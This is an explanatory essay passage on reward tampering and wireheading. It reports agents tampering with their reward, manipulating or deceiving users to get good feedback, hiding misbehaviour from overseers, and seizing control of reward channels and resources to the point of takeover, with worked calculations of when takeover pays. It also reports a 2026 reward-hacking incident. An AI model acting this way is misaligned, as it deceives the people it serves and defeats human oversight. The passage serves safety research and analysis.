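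They tested the method in REALab, where small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. The last row of the table shows an agent that learned from the true reward through a channel it could not tamper with.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with the tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
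| Approval of the action it took | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separately chosen action | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward through a secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |

Choosing actions separately reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. Episodes counted as tampering whenever the stored reward differed enough from the true one, so an agent could tamper by bumping into a block. Most of the improvement came from replacing reward with approval, which reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. An agent that maximises approval at each step has no reason to look for the blocks, so it collected apples until it happened to come near one, and then it tampered. With a second learning algorithm, choosing actions separately reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

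The proof fails if an action can raise its own score specifically. For example, an assistant might persuade its supervisor that persuading supervisors is good. Suppose tampering adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering. The average score for tampering is then 10 multiplied by the share of steps on which the agent tampers. If the agent tampers on 5% of steps, tampering averages 0.5, which is less than work scores, but at 20% it averages 2, which is more. Uesato and colleagues similarly suggest that their method might still work if such actions are rare enough initially.

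They also assume that the supervisor judges accurately. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from the true reward, and training took about 100 million steps. People could not rate that many actions, and they would often have to imagine the results of actions that nobody took. The experiments are good evidence that the method removes one incentive to tamper, but they do not show that people could provide the feedback it needs.

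### Letting users adjust the reward

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed using human feedback to adjust how an agent's reward is calculated. They expect future agents to learn mostly from measured results in the world. If a user wants to get fitter, for example, a neural network could turn measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The network would then be adjusted according to how satisfied the user was. Silver and Sutton suggested that this could let people correct a badly chosen reward before it did serious damage, though they did not present it as a guarantee.

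Byrnes objected that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. An agent can get good feedback through flattery, deception or pressure as well as through good work. It may also foresee that complaints will change its reward, which gives it a reason to prevent the complaints or hide whatever would cause them.

Kumar and colleagues had described a similar failure in 2020, in which a personal assistant encourages its user to play addictive games. The games make the user's wishes easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The assistant has not tampered with a sensor or a file, and the user may sincerely report being satisfied. Silver and Sutton's safeguard works as long as users notice a problem and can still act on it. A more capable agent would be better at keeping users from noticing or acting, so this safeguard also depends partly on limited capability.

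Everitt and colleagues discuss a design that avoids part of Byrnes's objection. The agent treats feedback as evidence of what the user wants, and it tries to satisfy those wishes rather than earn good feedback. Flattering the user would be pointless, because the agent learns nothing about the user's wishes from praise it has manipulated. But the agent would still have an incentive to gather information, and it might interrogate the user forcefully to get it. It would also depend on its designers' assumptions about how feedback relates to what people want. If those assumptions were wrong, it could treat a valid correction as uninformative and ignore it.

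## What an agent would do once it controlled its reward

Any defence of a reward channel may fail, so it matters what an agent would do once it controlled the channel. Some people expect it to do nothing, because with its reward fixed at the maximum it would have no reason to work or to cause trouble, and they expect its owners to switch it off. Others expect it to protect its reward from anyone who might cut it off, including its owners.

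### The contented addict

A wireheaded agent might be helpless, like a person in the middle of an intense drug high who cannot think clearly. A contributor to the online discussion *AGI and Wireheading* suggests that drugs have this effect because the brain's dopamine-based reward system also takes part in ordinary thinking. The contributor calls a helpless machine the optimistic story, and thinks a wireheaded machine might or might not be dangerous.

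Whether a machine would disable itself in this way depends on how it learns. Suppose the reward sensor on Osei's cleaning robot jams and reports a reward of 1 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.95, further training would move the robot's estimate of every action's value towards 20. The robot would then have no reason to prefer one action to another, and it would gradually lose its skills. A language model trained with GRPO would keep its skills, because GRPO changes nothing when all attempts at a task earn the same reward.

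Some people think hackable rewards could make AI safer. The AI researcher Joscha Bach proposed what he called the Lebowski theorem, which holds that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task harder than hacking its own reward function. If so, an AI that could easily reach its reward would have no use for greater intelligence and would stop before it became dangerous. Developers could also lock the reward function behind a puzzle that only a dangerously capable system could solve, so that a system that solved it would reward itself and stop. On this view, better protection for reward channels could do harm, because only very capable agents would ever be able to hack them.

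Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a related thought experiment, Orseau and Ring's "simpleton gambit". Someone promises an AI everything it could ever want if it turns itself into a harmless simpleton. Orseau and Ring judged that many of the designs they considered would probably accept.

Wireheading would not work as a safety valve for long, because developers want systems that do useful work. If a system hacked its reward and stopped, they would fix the weakness and try again. The safety-valve argument also assumes that an agent with the maximum reward today is indifferent to losing it tomorrow. The planning agent in the *AIXIjs* maze did stop looking for its dispenser once it had altered its sensors, but nothing in the maze could undo the change.

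### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that the outcome would be dangerous. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. The number is always right, so a badly chosen goal can't be the cause of what follows. A camera films the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

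Everything the agent has seen so far fits two hypotheses. Its reward could equal the number on the box or the number the camera records. These numbers have always been the same, so past observations cannot show which hypothesis is correct. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

| | Ordinary day | Paper in front of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the box | 0.6 | 0.6 |
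| Number the camera sees | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward predicted by the box hypothesis | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reward predicted by the camera hypothesis | 0.6 | 1 |
| Reward the agent receives | 0.6 | 1 |

The test refutes the box hypothesis, but no test could refute the camera hypothesis in the same way, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera.

Whether the test is worth running depends on how long the agent expects to keep collecting reward. Suppose it gives each hypothesis a 50% chance, earns 0.6 per step from honest work, and would lose one step's maximum reward of 1 by running the test. If the camera hypothesis is right, covering the camera will add 0.4 at every later step. The expected gain is therefore 0.2 per step, so the test increases the agent's expected total reward if more than five steps remain. If the agent gave the camera hypothesis only a one in a billion chance, more than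 2.5 billion steps would have to remain.

To rule out the hypothesis that reward equals what the camera sees, designers might cover the camera during training and press a button to tell the agent that those rewards don't count. In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen replied that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit, that reward equals what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. He thought it worth investigating whether enough complications of this kind might make the camera hypothesis too implausible for the agent to consider.

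### Why it would never have enough security

After the test, the agent wants the camera to see a 1 for as long as possible. If it has a 99% chance of keeping control of the camera through each year, its expected reward lasts 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 years. Raising the annual chance to 99.9% extends this to 1,000 years, and raising it to 99.99% extends it to 10,000. The second improvement lowers the annual risk of losing control by only 0.09 percentage points but adds 9,000 years.

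An agent that values all those years equally can therefore use any resources that would reduce the risk further. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter list asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference among the things that might damage the camera. They conclude that people would have to compete with the agent for every joule of usable energy on Earth, and that if the agent won, none would be left for growing food.

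People tend to feel that such an effort would be wasteful, but Cohen points out that it is unclear how to give an agent this feeling. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from the reward, but the penalty would have to pass through a channel that the agent now controls.

The podcast's interviewers asked why the agent would not do something easier, such as setting the memory cell that stores its reward to the maximum. Cohen agreed that it might, but said this would not be enough, because people could notice and shut the agent down the next day. The agent would also gain nothing by deleting its memories of low reward, because it judges such a plan by its current beliefs, and a false memory would not prevent a shutdown.

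Cohen also doubts that other AI systems could guard against such an agent. If they too are advanced reward maximisers, the agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse. He expects two equally powerful agents to cooperate, since a system for deflecting comets would protect the rewards of both. Designers could set two agents against each other by rewarding one for the other's failure, but he thinks the balance would collapse as soon as either gained an advantage.

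### Six assumptions and current systems

Cohen and colleagues rest their conclusion on six assumptions, and Cohen has designed one agent specifically to break the second.

| Assumption | An agent that does not meet it | Systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings, including the source of its reward, at least as well as people do | A learner that only repeats what worked | Mostly met by the best models, which reason about graders in detail but make mistakes |
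| It plans rationally under uncertainty and will pay for useful information | A very pessimistic planner | Partly met |
| It does not start out strongly convinced that its reward depends on the outside world | A chess program | Probably met by language models, which have read about graders |
| Experiments cost little compared with what it could gain | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards | Depends on the task and the planning horizon |
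| Some of its possible actions would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room | No known case |
| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat weaker ones in any contest that it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than its overseers | Not met against developers as a whole |

The record on the first two assumptions is mixed. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, for example, the agents ran experiments but acted on a theory of their scorer that seems to have been mistaken.

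The third assumption fails for a chess program because the hypothesis that winning brings reward is much simpler than the hypothesis that tampering does. To consider tampering, the program would have to suppose that a computer on a planet called Earth is simulating its game. An agent that works with cameras and computers already needs a detailed model of such things, so the tampering hypothesis adds little complexity.

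The argument also requires the agent to pursue reward, which trained models may not do. Cohen answers that an agent is unlikely to become far better than any person at maximising reward without trying to.

Current language models differ from Cohen's agent mainly in how far ahead they plan and whether they keep learning. They typically receive reward for one task at a time, and a deployed model with frozen weights has no long-term stream of reward to protect. Agents that kept learning after deployment, like those Silver and Sutton proposed, would be much closer to Cohen's agent.

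Freezing the weights does not fully answer Cohen's argument, however. He defines reward broadly, as any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. His example is a chatbot that learns what its user wants as it works and takes the words "perfect, that's great" as a sign of success. Even with fixed weights, it could try to get those words by interfering with its microphone. Cohen also expects agents without such feedback after training to be less useful for some work, which gives developers a reason to supply it.

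He doubted that his argument applied to agents too weak to take over the world, because people would shut them down for doing anything that looked bad. The agents of July 2026 had no prospect of taking over the world, yet they did things that looked very bad. A short planning horizon could explain this, because an agent that wants only a high score on its current task loses nothing if people shut it down afterwards. Agents can therefore do damage while pursuing a reward even if they would never try to defend it once they had it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) calls the July 2026 incident egregious misalignment and describes reward hacking as the first potentially serious danger of this kind to appear.

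### How a shorter horizon changes the result

Suppose people already give an agent the maximum reward, and the arrangement has a 99% chance of surviving each year. A successful takeover would raise that chance to 99.9%, while a failed one would end the reward at once. If s is the annual chance of keeping the reward and γ is the discount factor per year, the expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γs).

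| Discount factor per year | Value under human control | Value after a takeover | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 91 | 500 | 18% |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 93% |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 99% |

The most far-sighted agent would gamble on a 10% chance of getting more years of reward, even though it already receives the highest possible reward. Capping the reward at 1, as Cohen's box does, does not prevent this because the agent can still gain more years of reward. The agent that halves the value of a reward for each year of delay would gamble only if it were nearly certain to succeed.

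Designers usually apply the discount factor per step, and steps may be very short. For an agent that acts once a minute with a factor of 0.99, a reward one day away is worth about one two-millionth as much as an immediate one. The agent would therefore gain almost nothing from building defenses for its reward that take years to complete.

Cohen considers short-sighted agents a promising solution, and finds it hard to imagine one taking over the world within an hour. But an agent that maximises reward until a timer goes off might break the timer, so he says designers should instead ask how long breaking it would take. Anna Salamon made a similar point about heavy discounting in her talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, on work she credited mostly to the researcher Carl Shulman. She said an agent might hack the clock that measures its delays, and if designers gave the agent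 a more robust notion of time, it might try to invent a time machine. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that an agent can reach a distant goal through a series of steps that each bring reward quickly.

Cohen proposes making a short horizon harder to escape by sealing the agent in a room with the person who rewards it. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent could arrange outside would affect its reward. It can still learn from all earlier episodes, because limiting how far ahead an agent plans doesn't limit how far back it learns. It might manipulate the person in the room to get a better score, but it would gain nothing by persuading them to do something after they left. However, the agent can help the rest of the world only through what that person understands and carries out.

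Cohen's pessimistic agent instead considers many models of the world that fit its experience and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Suppose three models predict rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for covering the camera, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5 for honest work. The agent compares the worst predictions, 0.1 and 0.5, and keeps working. With enough models, at least one will predict a bad result for almost anything new. This protects against a first attempt at tampering, but it also discourages useful new ideas.

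### Paying an agent to leave its reward alone

An agent may also leave its reward channel alone if people already give it nearly everything it wants. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that an AI's decision to attack depends on how much it expects to get from cooperating, from a successful attack, and from a failed one. If its demands take few resources to satisfy, people can make cooperation the better choice.

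Salamon gave the example of an AI that can either cooperate for a sure reward or try to take over the universe, with an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it values the sure reward at 90% of what it would get from the whole universe, it cooperates, because 0.9 is more than 0.8. An agent would plausibly value the sure reward that highly only if it gained little from additional resources. For example, an AI that wants a small, fixed number of copies of some genome would gain nothing from controlling a second galaxy.

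*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, recommends training AIs to have preferences like this. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble pays $50 on average. It would also tend to prefer a modest, reliable payment to an uncertain rebellion. This training might not carry over to a badly misaligned AI in unfamiliar situations. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its authors said he was not confident that it would, but thought the chances were good enough to make it a useful extra defence.

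Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) applies the idea to agents that want reward. If an AI wants a high score on its current task, developers can give it one. If it wants the score to enter its training, they can calculate a change to its weights from a reward of 1 and never deploy the changed version. They withhold these rewards only when they catch the AI undermining their control.

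To find a sufficient payment, developers offer the AI a choice on a real task between a guaranteed payment and a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, with a neutral outcome if it loses. They adjust the payment until the AI is roughly indifferent. In theory, an AI with only cheap preferences would then attempt a takeover only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times the probability that developers will keep paying. If it thinks that probability is 95%, the threshold is about 94%. If it thinks the probability is 50%, the threshold falls to just below 50%.

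Redwood Research compares reward-seeking to hunger, which is harmless in people who have enough to eat but may drive others to steal. Punishing an AI each time developers catch it seeking reward can train it to hide this better, whereas giving it the reward removes much of its reason to hide. The AI might also do better safety research, because it could focus on the problem instead of the grader.

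One weakness of the proposal is that an AI may have other goals that are hard to satisfy. In Redwood Research's example, 90% of an AI's unwanted motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power, which would still drive its behavior after the rest was satisfied. The AI might also put in less effort once its reward is secure. Developers could train it to work harder, but this might teach it to want more than they can easily provide.

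Finding out what an AI wants is harder still. When Redwood Research tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. The denial may be accurate, or the model may have learned that developers disapprove of such preferences. In Shulman's version, people stop the payments if they suspect misbehaviour. Sotala and Yampolskiy also noticed that this gives the AI a reason to hide anything that might look suspicious, including innocent mistakes.

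Some developers might respond by withholding reward less readily. *Why just make an agent which cares only about binary rewards*, an online proposal, suggests rolling a die whenever a detector reports a takeover and punishing the AI only on a six. If the detector wrongly accused 6% of honest agents, the die roll would reduce their risk of punishment to 1%. But a guilty agent would also go unpunished five times in six, even if the detector caught it every time.

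Payment also works best when an AI cares about each task separately, as a model seeking reward only on its current task would. Redwood Research warns that such short-term preferences may not last through a long deployment. If an agent instead wants reward for as long as possible, developers would have to convince it that they can protect its reward better than it could itself. In the example with annual risks, they would fail if the agent had even an 11% chance of taking over.

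### From harmless to dangerous

Salamon divided AI systems into three ranges by power. If people are much stronger than the AI, they have little to fear from it. In the middle range, both sides gain from a deal, because the AI is more likely to receive its promised reward than to succeed in escaping. Once escape is more likely to succeed, the AI has no reason to accept. Forethought likewise expects payment to fail with AIs that are nearly certain to succeed in a rebellion, but to work with many earlier ones.

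The level of capability at which an agent becomes dangerous therefore depends on what it wants and how far ahead it looks:

| Agent | What it would probably do |
|---|---|
| Value-estimating learner that does not plan, with its reward stuck at the maximum | Drift towards aimless behaviour |
| Planner that wants reward only for its current task | Tamper if it can do so in time, perhaps causing damage, but not guard the reward afterwards |
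| Far-sighted reward maximiser with little chance of resisting people | Work as intended, or wait for a better opportunity |
| Far-sighted reward maximiser with a real chance of resisting people | Take over its reward and keep acquiring resources to protect it |
| Agent with only cheap, short-term preferences that trusts people to satisfy them | Cooperate until a takeover looks more reliable than their promise |

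In the numerical examples, the far-sighted agent becomes dangerous once it estimates a 10% chance of taking over successfully. For the agent with easily satisfied preferences, that threshold can be as high as 99%. Redwood Research points out that current AIs often attempt tasks too ambitious for them to complete reliably, so an overconfident agent might try to take over well before it could succeed.
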